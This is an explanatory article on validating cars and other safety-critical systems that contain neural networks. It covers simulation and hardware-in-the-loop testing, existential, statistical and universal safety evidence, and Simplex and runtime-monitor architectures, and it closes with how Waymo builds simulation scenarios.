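# Validating safety-critical systems that contain neural networks: simulation, hardware-in-the-loop testing and formal verification

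## Learning-enabled systems and three kinds of safety evidence

A safety-critical system, such as a car, train or aircraft, is one whose failure can kill people or destroy property. For decades engineers have made these systems safe enough by writing down what each part must do, building the part to that description and checking the result against it. This method works poorly for neural networks, because a network learns its behaviour from examples and nobody writes that behaviour down. Designers use them anyway because they handle camera images and other messy input far better than hand-written rules do. Engineers call a neural network used this way a learning-enabled component. The vehicle around it is a cyber-physical system, meaning software and machinery that act on each other over time.

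On June 24, 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. Manufacturers will have to back their safety claims with simulation, proving-ground tests and real-world trials, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Simulators and other virtual tools must also meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News (2026).

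### From sensor to brake

In a self-driving car, sensors such as cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) produce raw data. Perception turns the data into a list of objects with positions and speeds, planning picks a path and a speed, and control converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) calls all this the dynamic driving task, which excludes only strategic choices such as the destination. Under an amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), perceiving, planning and deciding on manoeuvres now count as tactical functions. Operational functions are the small, constant corrections that keep a car in its lane or at a proper distance from the car ahead. Adaptive cruise control, which maintains that distance, is simple enough that researchers use it as a standard test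 case.

Neural networks can sit at any link in the chain. In a modular design, each link is a separate component, and a network typically handles perception. In an end-to-end design, one network maps camera images directly to driving commands; NVIDIA's Dave-2 is a well-known example. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) tested both kinds of design on the same small vehicle. Its modular system used conventional formulas for the last step, one to steer towards the planned waypoints and another to hold the speed.

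Whether a car is modular or end-to-end affects what anyone can check. In a modular car, a tester can read an intermediate output, such as "cyclist, 12 metres, moving left", and compare it with the truth. The tester of an end-to-end car sees only the pixels going in and the brake command coming out. Nobody has a precise definition of a cyclist in pixels, so a requirement about cyclists is hard even to write down.

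### What a neural network computes

A neural network is a long piece of arithmetic. Its unit, the neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A very common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive sums alone and replaces negative ones with zero. A single neuron could already work as a crude distance-keeper:

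braking = max(0, 0.8 × closing speed − 0.1 × gap)

With a gap of 40 metres and a closing speed of 3 metres per second, the sum is −1.6 and the car does not brake. At 20 metres and 5 metres per second, the sum is 2 and the car brakes at 2 m/s². Real networks have from a few hundred to billions of weights, and feed the outputs of one layer of neurons into the next. Each ReLU acts as a switch. Once every switch has a fixed position, the network reduces to a linear formula, but *n* switches allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, so checking them one by one is practical only for tiny networks.

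*Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ways to train a neural network controller, which sets its weights. Reinforcement learning uses repeated trial and error until the behaviour seems to settle. Imitation learning uses demonstrations by a human operator or a conventional controller. Neither method generally guarantees that the trained controller will always behave as its designers wanted.

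Checking the code line by line reveals little about how a neural network will behave. The program that runs the network is a few loops of multiplication and addition, and it is the same whether the car brakes for a cyclist or drives on. In hand-written software, a reviewer can find and test the lines that implement a rule such as "brake when the gap falls below 20 metres", but in a network the corresponding behaviour depends on all the weights together. The reviewer also lacks a full requirement to compare the weights with, because, as *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains* (Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues, 2023) notes, the training examples specify the intended function only implicitly. An ordinary trained network returns the same output every time it receives the same input, so the concern is mostly about untested inputs rather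 than randomness.

Safety engineers also require far lower failure rates than machine learning usually delivers. For the most critical systems, Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues give a target of about 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour of operation, or one in roughly 114,000 years. An accuracy of 99% counts as excellent for a typical AI system, but a perception network with that accuracy, processing ten images a second, would make a mistake every ten seconds on average. Most of those mistakes would do no harm, since the next image corrects them. Even so, an accuracy score alone does not establish the rate of dangerous failures, so someone has to provide a separate argument connecting the two.

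### Operating conditions, hazards and loops

Safety claims about a vehicle hold only under stated conditions. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work, including kinds of road, speeds, weather, time of day and traffic. An ODD can be narrow. For example, the EU's 2026 rules for automated valet parking cover parking areas and cap the speed at 30 km/h.

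A hazard is a situation that can lead to harm, such as closing fast on a stationary queue. Traditional safety engineering focuses on hazards caused by a malfunction, such as a broken sensor or a flipped bit in memory, which EU law covers under functional safety. EU law separately covers hazards that arise without a malfunction under operational safety, including those caused by fog, low sun, foreseeable misuse and missed detections. Neural networks mainly add operational hazards, because a network can fail to detect a pedestrian even when its code runs exactly as written.

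Testers can run a system in an open or a closed loop. Replaying recorded video to a driving network is open-loop testing, because the network's braking has no effect on the next frame. In a closed loop, braking changes the next frame. If the network brakes slightly too late, the car ahead appears nearer in the next image, and the network may soon be handling situations that were rare in its training data. Elimelech and colleagues therefore consider it inadequate to check a controller in isolation when the requirement concerns the whole vehicle. Closed loops also create many more cases to test. If the driver ahead chooses among five pedal positions once a second, a 20-second run can unfold in about 95 trillion ways.

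The literature uses "verification" and "validation" loosely. In Pezze and Young's textbook, verification checks one description against another, such as a program against its specification, while validation compares a description, or the running system, with what people need. A car that always keeps 10 metres from the car ahead, as its specification requires, passes verification but fails validation if 10 metres is too little on an icy motorway. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) makes nearly the same distinction, and uses "validation" for the testing of full prototypes in simulated surroundings. "Formal verification" has kept the narrower meaning of mathematical proof.

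### The ladder of test set-ups

Closed-loop tests differ in how much of the vehicle and its surroundings is real.

| Set-up | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop (SIL) | The driving software | Sensors, vehicle and world |
| Hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) | The on-board computer or a sensor, running in real time | The rest of the vehicle and the world |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop (VIL) | A moving vehicle | Everything its sensors report |
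| Mixed reality | A moving vehicle and its live sensor data | Objects inserted into that data |
| Test track | Everything, with staged traffic | Nothing |
| Public road | Everything | Nothing |

Software-in-the-loop testing is cheap and safe, and testers can run it on many computers at once. Hardware-in-the-loop testing includes the system's actual computer, with its real timing and connections, but can run no faster than real time.

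The rig that Lambertenghi and colleagues built shows how the middle rungs work. Infrared cameras around an indoor track measured the position of a small vehicle and sent it to a simulator, which placed a virtual copy of the vehicle at the same spot. In vehicle-in-the-loop runs, the simulator drew the complete view from that spot, and the driving software reacted to it by driving the real vehicle. In mixed-reality runs, the simulator drew only selected objects, such as an obstacle, and the rig pasted them into the live camera picture. For the depth data, the rig compared the real and virtual distances at each point and kept the shorter one, so that a virtual box hid the real wall behind it. The vehicle could hit a virtual obstacle without being damaged.

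Tests on the lower rungs can be run more often and can cover more dangerous situations. They also leave more room for a reality gap, the difference between how a system behaves in a test and in the world. Lambertenghi and colleagues trace this gap to mismatches between simulated and real sensors and between simulated and real vehicle motion.

### Existential, statistical and universal evidence

On any rung, and in a proof as well, the result is a statement about failures. Corso and colleagues supply a convenient notation for it. Let *x* stand for everything the outside world does during a run, *f(x)* for the run that results, and ψ for the safety property. The statement then has one of three logical forms:

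- **Existential:** there is an *x* for which *f(x)* violates ψ.
- **Statistical:** if *x* follows a given probability distribution, *f(x)* violates ψ with a probability below *p*, at a stated level of confidence.
- **Universal:** for every *x* in a given set, *f(x)* satisfies ψ, provided that *f* describes the system correctly.

Suppose a car drives at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), 40 metres behind another car travelling at the same speed, and the car ahead starts to brake at some constant rate. The safety property is that the gap never falls below 10 metres. To simplify the arithmetic, a crude stand-in replaces the neural controller. It does nothing for one second after the car ahead starts to brake, then brakes at 6 m/s² until the gap stops shrinking.

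If the car ahead brakes at 7 m/s², it stops within about 64 metres. The follower needs 105 metres to stop, including 30 during the delay, but has only 104 before it reaches the other car's bumper, so the two collide at low speed. That one run proves the existential claim, and no number of successful runs can disprove it.

Now suppose that drivers in real traffic brake harder than 6 m/s² once in a thousand times. A tester who draws 300 braking manoeuvres at random has about a 74% chance of seeing no violation. If the true failure rate were 1% or higher, the chance of 300 runs without a violation would be less than 5%, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.049. A tester who sees no violation can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

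Proving the universal claim requires no sampling. Harder braking by the car ahead always leaves a smaller gap, so checking the hardest braking in the set is enough. At 6 m/s², the car ahead stops in 75 metres and the follower stops 10 metres behind it. The property therefore holds for every constant braking rate from 0 to 6 m/s².

Three statements are true of the same car: it can crash, it violates the property in fewer than 1% of braking manoeuvres, and it never violates the property as long as the car ahead brakes no harder than 6 m/s². When a manufacturer announces that a system "passed", it is useful to ask which of these statements the tests or proofs support.

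Testers look for existential evidence by falsification, a search for an *x* that breaks the property. Finding one is strong evidence, but finding none is weak evidence of safety because the search may have been poor. *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (2021) compared four falsification algorithms on a set of AI-controlled systems, and each missed failures in at least one system where another algorithm found them. One algorithm found a violation in 25 of 30 attempts on one cruise-control network but in only 1 of 30 on another network for the same task. A team that ran it once on the second network would very likely have found no violation.

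Statistical evidence depends on the distribution of conditions in which it was collected. If the example car moves to a city where people brake harder, its failure rate goes up even though the car is the same. The usual models also assume that the failure probability is constant and that each mile is independent of the next. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) warns that software updates and changing environments can break those assumptions, so these models may not suit a car that is updated regularly.

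Universal evidence depends on the model. If worn tyres reduce the follower's braking from 6 to 5 m/s², the same 6 m/s² stop by the car ahead ends in a collision. The proof contains no error, but it assumed that the follower could brake at 6 m/s². Proofs are also hard to get. Whether a system can ever reach an unsafe state is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question for all systems, and Elimelech and colleagues regard this kind of analysis as limited to relatively simple or specially constrained ones. Corso and colleagues judged in 2020 that networks with millions of parameters were generally too large for proofs about their weights. Such networks need black-box testing, which looks only at inputs and outputs. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* similarly says that nobody can guarantee that a complex autonomous system in the physical world will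 be safe in every situation, so testers have to estimate whether its performance is acceptable.

Simulation can produce existential or statistical evidence, depending on how the tester chooses the runs. A search that favours scenarios likely to cause failure finds failures quickly, but the share of its runs that fail is not a failure rate unless the tester corrects for that bias. Random sampling from traffic data does give a failure rate, but most of the computing time goes to simulating uneventful driving. Tests with real hardware and tests on a track are too slow for large samples, so they usually produce existential evidence, such as a computer missing its deadline or a car failing to stop for a dummy. Driving on public roads provides data for statistical claims. Of these methods, only formal verification can establish a universal claim. If the property is false, verification may produce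 a counterexample, which is existential evidence about the model and still needs checking on the real vehicle. On a hard problem, verification can run out of time without an answer.

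## Safety architectures and how published designs have been validated

Proving properties of large perception networks is hard, so engineers usually leave the network unproved and surround it with components that limit the harm it can do. This arrangement is called a safety architecture. Engineers used the approach before machine learning, for instance to contain commercial software they could not fully check. According to *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023), a conference talk, certifying systems that use machine learning will inevitably require such architectures, yet there is little guidance on how to choose one.

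### Redundant channels and shared failures

A redundant system has two or more channels that do the same job, so that it can keep working if one fails. Identical channels, such as two computers running the same network, can protect against a broken chip or a flipped bit. They don't help when the network fails to detect a pedestrian, because both copies process the same image and make the same error. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about replication in general, since a fault in the algorithm is present in every copy. Diverse channels use different sensors, algorithms or training data so that one may detect what another misses.

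A system with three channels can take a vote. *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-channel design for motorway driving. Each channel handles the whole process from sensor data to steering and braking commands. Diverse channels rarely produce identical outputs, even when all of them work, so two voters running in parallel check for outputs that are similar enough. If two channels agree, their command goes to the steering and brakes. Otherwise, the car carries out a pre-stored minimal risk manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop.

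Voting fails dangerously when two channels make the same error and outvote the third. It also fails when two channels have stopped sending commands and the third is wrong, because the voters in this design forward the command of the only remaining channel.

The benefit of redundancy depends almost entirely on how often channels fail together. Suppose either of two channels can stop the car, and each misses one obstacle in a thousand. If the misses are independent, the probability that both channels miss the same obstacle is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. Now suppose 10% of each channel's misses have a shared cause that makes both channels miss, such as dense fog or a gap in the training data. Shared causes then produce a double miss with a probability of 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001. The remaining misses coincide by chance with a probability of 0.0009², or about 0.0000008, so the total is about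 one in ten thousand, roughly a hundred times the probability for independent misses.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Double misses per million obstacles |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 0.1% | 2 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 10% | 101 |

Making each channel more reliable reduces double misses less when the channels share some of their misses. If each channel becomes ten times more reliable but 10% of its misses are still shared, double misses become only ten times rarer, compared with a hundred times rarer if the channels were independent.

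A manufacturer that claims two channels fail independently has to support the claim. The direct way is to run both channels on the same scenes and count the obstacles that both miss. Bounding the rate of joint misses at one in a million takes about three million obstacles without a joint miss, by the same calculation that gave a bound of 1% from 300 braking manoeuvres without a failure. Engineers can also argue from the design by listing what the channels share, such as a power supply, a clock, a set of labelled images or a dirty windscreen, and removing what they can. This eliminates particular causes of joint failure but doesn't give a failure rate.

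### Runtime monitors with a fallback

A runtime monitor checks a learning-enabled component during operation and triggers a safe reaction when the check fails. Some monitors, such as the one in the research braking system SMIRK, check for inputs unlike the training data. Others compare the network's output with data from a second sensor, or enforce limits on the vehicle's speed and distance regardless of the network's output.

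Drago and colleagues describe several variants of the doer/checker/fallback architecture. The doer drives the car, and the checker compares each path the doer plans with its own model of the surroundings. The fallback continuously computes a way to stop the car. Two simple selectors pass on the doer's commands by default and switch to the fallback's when the checker rejects the doer's path.

A missed alarm lets a dangerous path through. Suppose a network misses one obstacle in a thousand and a monitor catches 99% of those misses. One obstacle in 100,000 then gets past both. But the 99% has to be measured on obstacles that this network misses. A monitor that detects 99% of all obstacles may do much worse on those, because both can fail from a common cause. A grey car in fog, for example, is hard for almost any detector.

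False alarms matter because a monitor checks so often. At ten checks a second, a false alarm in one check out of 10,000 causes a needless stop about every 17 minutes. At one in a million, it causes one about every 28 hours of driving. An emergency stop on a motorway can itself cause a collision, so a designer cannot keep making the monitor more sensitive until it misses nothing.

Delay also matters, because a vehicle moving at 30 metres per second travels 3 metres in every tenth of a second between the fault and the reaction. The fallback also has to work in the situation where it takes over, and a stop that is safe on a straight road may not be safe in a tunnel or halfway through a lane change.

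Drago and colleagues built mathematical models of four architectures to see how these factors interact. They assumed a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour for every complex part, such as a driving channel or a checker, and 10⁻⁶ per hour for every voter or selector. In the baseline, 12.5% of the complex parts' failures had a common cause, 30% of failures produced wrong output rather than no output, and the stored stop manoeuvre succeeded 85% of the time. The models included no repairs.

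Over 35,000 operating hours, the safest design had two layers, a primary and a backup, each with its own checker. Triple redundancy kept the car driving longest when its channels seldom disagreed. When they disagreed often, it came last on both safety and continuity, because each failed vote triggered a stop manoeuvre that could fail. Over an unlimited period, the layered design ended in an unsafe state more often than the two designs that try to stop the car at the first failure, because it can keep the car driving on the primary layer after the backup has failed. If the primary layer then fails too, the car has at best a stored stop manoeuvre left, which does not always succeed.

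The numbers in these models are estimates, partly based on guidelines from an industry working group, and Drago and colleagues gave comparable parts the same failure rate in every design because no data justified different ones. A constant failure rate also describes random computer breakdowns better than the failures of a perception network, which occur in scenes the network cannot handle and may recur on the same foggy morning. The models are more informative about how the results depend on the inputs. When the success rate of the stored stop manoeuvre varied between 75% and 95%, the long-run results changed most for the two designs that stop at the first failure. A manufacturer that chooses one of these designs should put much of its testing effort into that manoeuvre.

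### Simplex and its switching rule

The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered, began as a way to try out new controllers on dangerous machinery. It pairs an unverified high-performance controller, here the neural network, with a simple verified one, and a monitor switches between them. The monitor checks only whether the system is in the recoverable region, the set of states from which the simple controller could still rescue it. It does not assess how well the network drives.

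In its strict form, the rule runs through the same steps at every tick of the control loop:

1. Measure the current state, such as position and speed.
2. Predict the state at the next tick if the network's command goes through.
3. If the predicted state lies in the recoverable region, forward the command.
4. Otherwise, hand control to the verified controller.

A system that starts in the region stays safe because commands reach the motors only if they lead to another recoverable state.

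The monitor's switching rule has to allow for the worst command the network can give before the switch takes effect. For example, if a car is travelling at 30 metres per second towards a stationary lorry and its verified controller only brakes, at 6 m/s², stopping takes 30² / (2 × 6) = 75 metres. If measuring, switching and building up brake pressure take 0.3 seconds, the car covers another 9 metres at constant speed before it starts braking, so the monitor has to switch at least 84 metres from the lorry. If it switches at 75 metres, the car hits the lorry at about 37 km/h. If the network can accelerate the car at 3 m/s² during those 0.3 seconds, the monitor has to switch at least 89 metres away.

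Control should return to the network only when the system is in a smaller region, well inside the recoverable one. Otherwise the system may switch repeatedly between controllers at the boundary, which can make it unstable even if each controller is stable on its own.

The safety argument for a Simplex system therefore needs evidence that the estimated region contains no unrecoverable states, that the switch always happens in time, that the verified controller and the brakes work, and that the measured state is correct. It needs no evidence about the quality of the neural controller. Showing that the measured state is correct is the hard part for cars. If the only obstacle detector is a neural network and it misses a lorry, the monitor will calculate that the road is clear and leave the neural controller in charge.

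### A mapping study of 38 publications

A systematic mapping study, a literature review that classifies and counts publications, gives some idea of how far researchers have tested designs like these. It covers software architectures for AI-based mobility systems, mainly cars and aircraft. Two reviewers searched three digital libraries and found 1,639 records, or 1,520 after removing duplicates. They voted on titles, then abstracts, then full texts, which left 141 publications. Of these, 38 contained enough detail on the reviewers' questions to analyse.

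Redundancy was one of the most popular safety patterns, and runtime monitoring was also common. Watchdogs (timers that react when a component stops responding), hypervisors and self-checking components appeared less often. More than half of the publications presented their architectures informally, as boxes and arrows without a defined meaning, and just over 10% used a formal or semi-formal notation. An informal drawing can't be used to calculate whether a fault in one component can reach another, though it may be enough for a discussion.

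Over half of the solutions proposed in the reviewed publications had no validation or evaluation. Researchers who did test their solutions mostly used simulation or experiments, which the reviewers did not count as validation of the actual system. Eight publications explicitly addressed deep neural networks, and the reviewers found only one application of such networks that had been assessed in an industrial case study.

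These results are limited because the search depended on phrases such as "software architecture" and "software design", so it could easily miss a control engineer's paper about a switching rule. With 38 publications, reclassifying one shifts a percentage by 2.6 points. The preprint also gives the number of records as both 1,693 and 1,639, but only 1,639 fits the 119 duplicates and 1,520 remaining records. Manufacturers may also test their architectures without publishing the results, which a literature search would miss.

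Another mapping study, *On architectural tactics for resource-constrained and safety-critical AI-based systems*, followed references from paper to paper instead of relying on keywords and included 217 publications. This suggests that the 38 publications are a small part of the relevant literature. The difference between the two counts does not measure what the keyword search missed, because the larger study has a different scope and covers small devices in any safety-critical field. "Over half" is best read as describing only the 38 publications, and the scarcity of industrial tests seems the more robust finding.

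### Simplex on a pendulum and a rover

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested the design on physical machines. A hypervisor (software that divides a computer into isolated parts) split one computer in two. The neural network ran in one part, and the monitor, the backup controller and the connections to the motors were in the other, so a crash or a cyberattack in the neural network's part could not reach them directly.

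Their first machine was a Furuta pendulum, a pole that a motor has to balance upright by swinging a horizontal arm. It falls within moments if control fails, which makes it a demanding test of timing. The network was tiny, with 769 adjustable numbers, and the researchers trained it in simulation. For the backup controller, they calculated an ellipsoid in the space of angles and angular speeds that should lie entirely within the recoverable region:

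R = {x : xᵀPx < 1}

The state *x* consists of two angles and two angular speeds, and the matrix *P* sets the shape of the ellipsoid. The monitor uses xᵀPx as an instability index. The index is 0 when the pole is perfectly balanced, and the monitor switches to the backup when it reaches 1. The network regains control once the index falls below 0.1. In the run Nesti and colleagues show, a push drives the index up, the monitor switches, and the backup steadies the pole.

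They also checked the ellipsoid by sampling states on its boundary in simulation while varying the model's parameters by 5%. The backup recovered every sampled state, but they acknowledge that sampling gives no absolute guarantee. Because time and computing resources were tight, their monitor tested the current state instead of the predicted one, so one bad command could in principle carry the pole out of the recoverable region between two checks. They relied on the ellipsoid being much smaller than the true recoverable region to prevent this, and no such escape occurred in their experiments.

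The control loop had 4 milliseconds per cycle. Over 10,000 measurements, the longest round trip through the network took 3.976 milliseconds, which left 24 microseconds to spare. A later cycle could take longer than any of those measured and miss the deadline. The design allows for this because the monitor also checks whether the network's output is fresh.

The second machine was a four-wheeled rover that drove a course of about 20 metres with two bends in a laboratory corridor. Its network took three lidar distances (left, ahead and right) and produced a speed and a turning rate. The monitor defined three zones around the rover. The backup capped the speed at 1.5 m/s in the outer zone and 1 m/s in the middle zone. In the inner zone, it stopped the rover until a human operator intervened.

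| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Driving at a wall or obstacle at close to top speed, about 3 m/s | The rover stopped without a collision |
| A cardboard box thrown in front of the moving rover | The safety stop began within one 100-millisecond lidar cycle |
| A simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands | The rover finished the course, with the zones limiting its speed at several points |

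The rover follows the Simplex pattern, but the evidence for its backup comes from tests rather than proof. Nesti and colleagues set the speed limits by experiment because the wheels slid on the smooth floor. They kept the side zones small because larger ones would have caused many false alarms in a corridor only two metres wide. They justified the small zones partly on the grounds that the network never commands more than 1 m/s, but the simulated attack removed that limit. The rover still finished the attacked run, which shows only that the small zones were sufficient once. In the terms used earlier, these results are existential, because they show that the safety mechanism can work but not how often it does.

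### Perception Simplex and its successor

Bansal and colleagues designed Perception Simplex for cases where the neural network never detects an obstacle. They found four fatal crashes under automated control for which investigators had published reports. In three, the system had failed to detect a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier. In the fourth, it kept reclassifying a pedestrian and eventually ignored them.

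The safety layer contains a second obstacle detector that involves no learning. It does much less than a perception network, because to avoid a collision a car has to know that something is there and how far away it is, but not what kind of object it is. The detector needs a strict limit on how much it can overestimate distance, since an overestimate can cause a fatal collision, while an underestimate only delays the car.

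The detector is a geometric algorithm called Depth Clustering. A lidar sends out a stack of beams at fixed angles, and on a flat road each successive beam hits the ground further away. The algorithm calculates the slope between neighbouring hits. This slope is 0° on a flat road and 90° on a vertical surface. When the slope changes by more than 10°, the algorithm registers an obstacle.

The algorithm is simple enough to allow a proof. If two beams hit an upright obstacle, the slope must rise from 0° to 90° in two steps. At least one step is then 45° or more, well over the threshold, so the algorithm is certain to detect the obstacle. If only one beam hits it, detection depends on the angle to the last hit on the ground, which the researchers also worked out. An obstacle at distance *x* is certain to be detected if its height is at least about *kx + b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the lidar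 and the algorithm's settings. The researchers extended the analysis to sloping roads, leaning obstacles and obstacles that do not touch the ground.

The guarantee holds only if every beam that hits something returns a signal, which excludes mirror-like surfaces and deliberate attacks on the lidar. An obstacle 75 metres away must also be at least 17 centimetres wide, and at least one beam must reach the ground in front of it. Haze cuts the lidar's range by a factor of ten and dense fog by a factor of a hundred, according to typical values that Bansal and colleagues cite.

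Such limits determine how fast a car can safely drive. With the braking rate and the 0.3-second delay from the lorry example, a car that detects obstacles at 75 metres can safely drive at up to about 102 km/h. If haze reduces that distance to 7.5 metres, the maximum safe speed falls to about 28 km/h. A network may well detect obstacles much further away in haze, but nobody has proved that it always will.

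Bansal and colleagues ran the geometric detector on recorded lidar data from the Waymo Open Dataset. They tested the complete design in software-in-the-loop simulation, injecting faults to suppress the network's detections. The proof covers the detector under its stated conditions, and the simulation checks whether the surrounding software reacts as designed.

Perception Simplex can react only by bringing the car to a full stop, and it does so for obstacles beside the lane as well as in it. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) tries to reduce the needless stops by letting the two layers exchange information. In one direction, the safety layer sends the position of a missed obstacle to the planner, which can then propose a new path. The car follows that path only if the safety layer can verify it, and brakes otherwise. This link cannot weaken the safety guarantee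 as long as the verification is sound and the car can still brake in time after waiting for the planner.

The safety layer in turn relies on the network for the position of the lane markings, so that it brakes only for obstacles in the car's own lane and releases the throttle for those in the next lane. Safety engineers normally do not let a verified part rely on an unverified one. Bansal and colleagues allow it if the information it relies on is independent of the function being protected, meaning that neither output feeds into the other. They prove that, under this condition, a failure of obstacle detection alone cannot cause a collision.

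Independence in this sense is weaker than in the calculation with two channels. Lane detection and obstacle detection may use the same camera, and low sun can disable both without either feeding into the other. If both fail, the safety layer may place a lorry in the wrong lane and not brake for it. Bansal and colleagues derive the risk for this case. Let *f₁* be the probability that a lane error causes a failure by itself, *f₂* the probability that a missed obstacle does so in an unprotected car, and *f₃* the probability that the lane error misleads the safety layer. With both faults present, the probability of failure is:

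- *f₁* for Perception Simplex
- *f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃* for Synergistic Simplex
- *f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂* for the network alone

They call the added risk marginal, but its size depends on the values. With *f₁* = 0.1, *f₂* = 0.9 and *f₃* = 0.5, the three probabilities are 10%, about 51% and 91%. They also correctly point out that neither design guarantees anything when lane detection fails, so the frequency of joint failures is the number to measure before using this link.

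Bansal and colleagues ran the tests in two simulators. In CARLA, a driving simulator, they compared the network alone, Perception Simplex, and the new design with only the lane link active. The road had no traffic, the weather was clear, and the obstacle stood still. To simulate a missed detection, they recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. Each design drove ten times in each of two situations, for 60 runs in total.

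When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the network alone crashed in all ten runs, while both protected designs stopped in time in every run. When the obstacle was in the next lane, none of the three crashed. The network alone completed the route in every run, Perception Simplex in one, and the new design in seven. Completed runs took about 15 seconds with either protected design and 10.5 seconds with the network alone.

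The researchers did not test the two links together. They tested the link to the planner in another simulator, nuPlan, because the network in CARLA could not accept outside constraints. In nuPlan, the car completed 29 of 39 routes past an obstacle that the network had missed. It succeeded when the planner began to change lanes before the car reached the safety layer's braking zone.

The lane link clearly reduced needless stops in this scenario. The evidence on collisions is weaker, because ten random runs without a crash would show only that the crash rate is below 26%, at 95% confidence, and these runs were near-repeats of one scene. The safety claim therefore depends on the proof, which covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away from the car, and not a pedestrian who steps into the road. The reality gap also applies, since neither simulator can test how a real lidar performs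 on wet asphalt.

### A perception monitor on a model car

A monitor can also compare the outputs of two neural networks. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) describes such a monitor, built for a one-eighth-scale model car. One network detected objects in images from a stereo camera, and the other detected them in data from a lidar camera. The monitor used the car's speed and steering angle to calculate a region of interest around the car. It then compared the two lists of objects inside that region by type, distance, width and height, and raised an alarm if any object on one list had no match on the other.

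Aslam and colleagues tested three scenes, all with the car standing still. In the first two, they placed a wooden dummy where only the lidar camera could detect it. The monitor correctly raised no alarm when the dummy stood outside the region of interest and raised one when it stood inside. In the third, both cameras detected a traffic light inside the region, and the monitor correctly raised no alarm. These results show that the comparison logic works, but they don't provide rates of missed or false alarms. The researchers left the car's reaction to an alarm for later work.

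Because the sensors run at different speeds, the monitor reports a mismatch only after an object has gone unmatched for a set time. This delay needs testing before the design goes into a moving car, because a car at motorway speed would travel 15 metres during a half-second delay.

The other feature is that the monitor reports two empty lists as consistent, so it raises no alarm when both networks miss a pedestrian. Both networks were versions of the same compact detector, YOLO Nano, and the distances on both lists came from the same lidar camera. None of the three scenes included an object that both networks missed.

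## How a simulation campaign is built, run and scored

Manufacturers run most of their scenario tests in simulation because it is cheap and safe. In a simulation campaign, engineers decide which situations matter, turn them into runs, score the results, investigate the failures, and repeat the process when the software changes.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes one such campaign at Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in US cities. The campaign covers emergencies that other people cause, such as a driver running a red light. Waymo wants a result within several weeks of picking a candidate release, so it cannot stage every scenario on a track.

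### Where the scenarios come from

Waymo's engineers begin with the ODD. They list combinations of road user, manoeuvre, position and road feature, then remove those that the ODD excludes or that cannot lead to a conflict. For example, if the service never makes unprotected left turns, they remove every scenario that contains one. They also note circumstances that could affect the system's performance, such as a steep hill, a low sun or an object hidden from view.

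Next they compare the list with records of human crashes. Police reports contain little about the seconds before an impact, and some kinds of collision often go unreported. Waymo therefore adds dashcam footage and studies that recorded ordinary people's driving, which also supply realistic speeds and braking rates. The third source is Waymo's own test driving. When a test car encounters a conflict that isn't in the library, engineers add a set of scenarios based on it.

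All three sources are incomplete. The list of combinations contains only categories that somebody thought of, crash records describe the mistakes of human drivers, and driving logs contain few rare events. Academic testers often don't use crash records. They generally choose the parameters themselves, according to *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026).

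### From a sentence to a concrete run

Testers commonly describe scenarios at the three levels of detail proposed in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018). A functional scenario is a description in words. A logical scenario turns that description into parameters with ranges. A concrete scenario gives each parameter one value, which a simulator needs to run it.

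| Level | Example: a cut-in on a motorway |
|---|---|
| Functional | A slower car moves into the lane just ahead of the test car |
| Logical | Gap at the cut-in: 10 to 50 metres; speed difference: 0 to 8 m/s |
| Concrete | Gap: 20 metres; speed difference: 6 m/s |

The crude controller from the braking example, with its one-second delay and its braking rate of 6 m/s², can drive the test car here too. If the other car holds its speed, the test car loses *v* metres of gap during the delay, where *v* is the speed difference, and another *v*²/12 metres while braking. With an initial gap of *g*:

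smallest gap = *g* − *v* − *v*²/12

For the concrete scenario in the table, the result is 20 − 6 − 3 = 11 metres. A negative result means a collision.

The logical scenario leaves out many parameters, and *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) assumes that this is unavoidable because nobody can list every relevant one. A tester who omits a parameter in effect fixes it at a single value, often without noticing. This scenario, for example, omits braking by the other car. With a gap of 20 metres and a speed difference of 8 m/s, the formula leaves 6.7 metres to spare. If the other car brakes at 3 m/s² as soon as it has moved over, the test car needs a gap of almost 30 metres and crashes.

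### What the simulator computes

Many times per simulated second, the simulator calculates the sensor data, passes it to the driving software, receives steering and braking commands, and moves the test car and the other road users. Engineers can simplify each of these steps, but each simplification leaves something untested.

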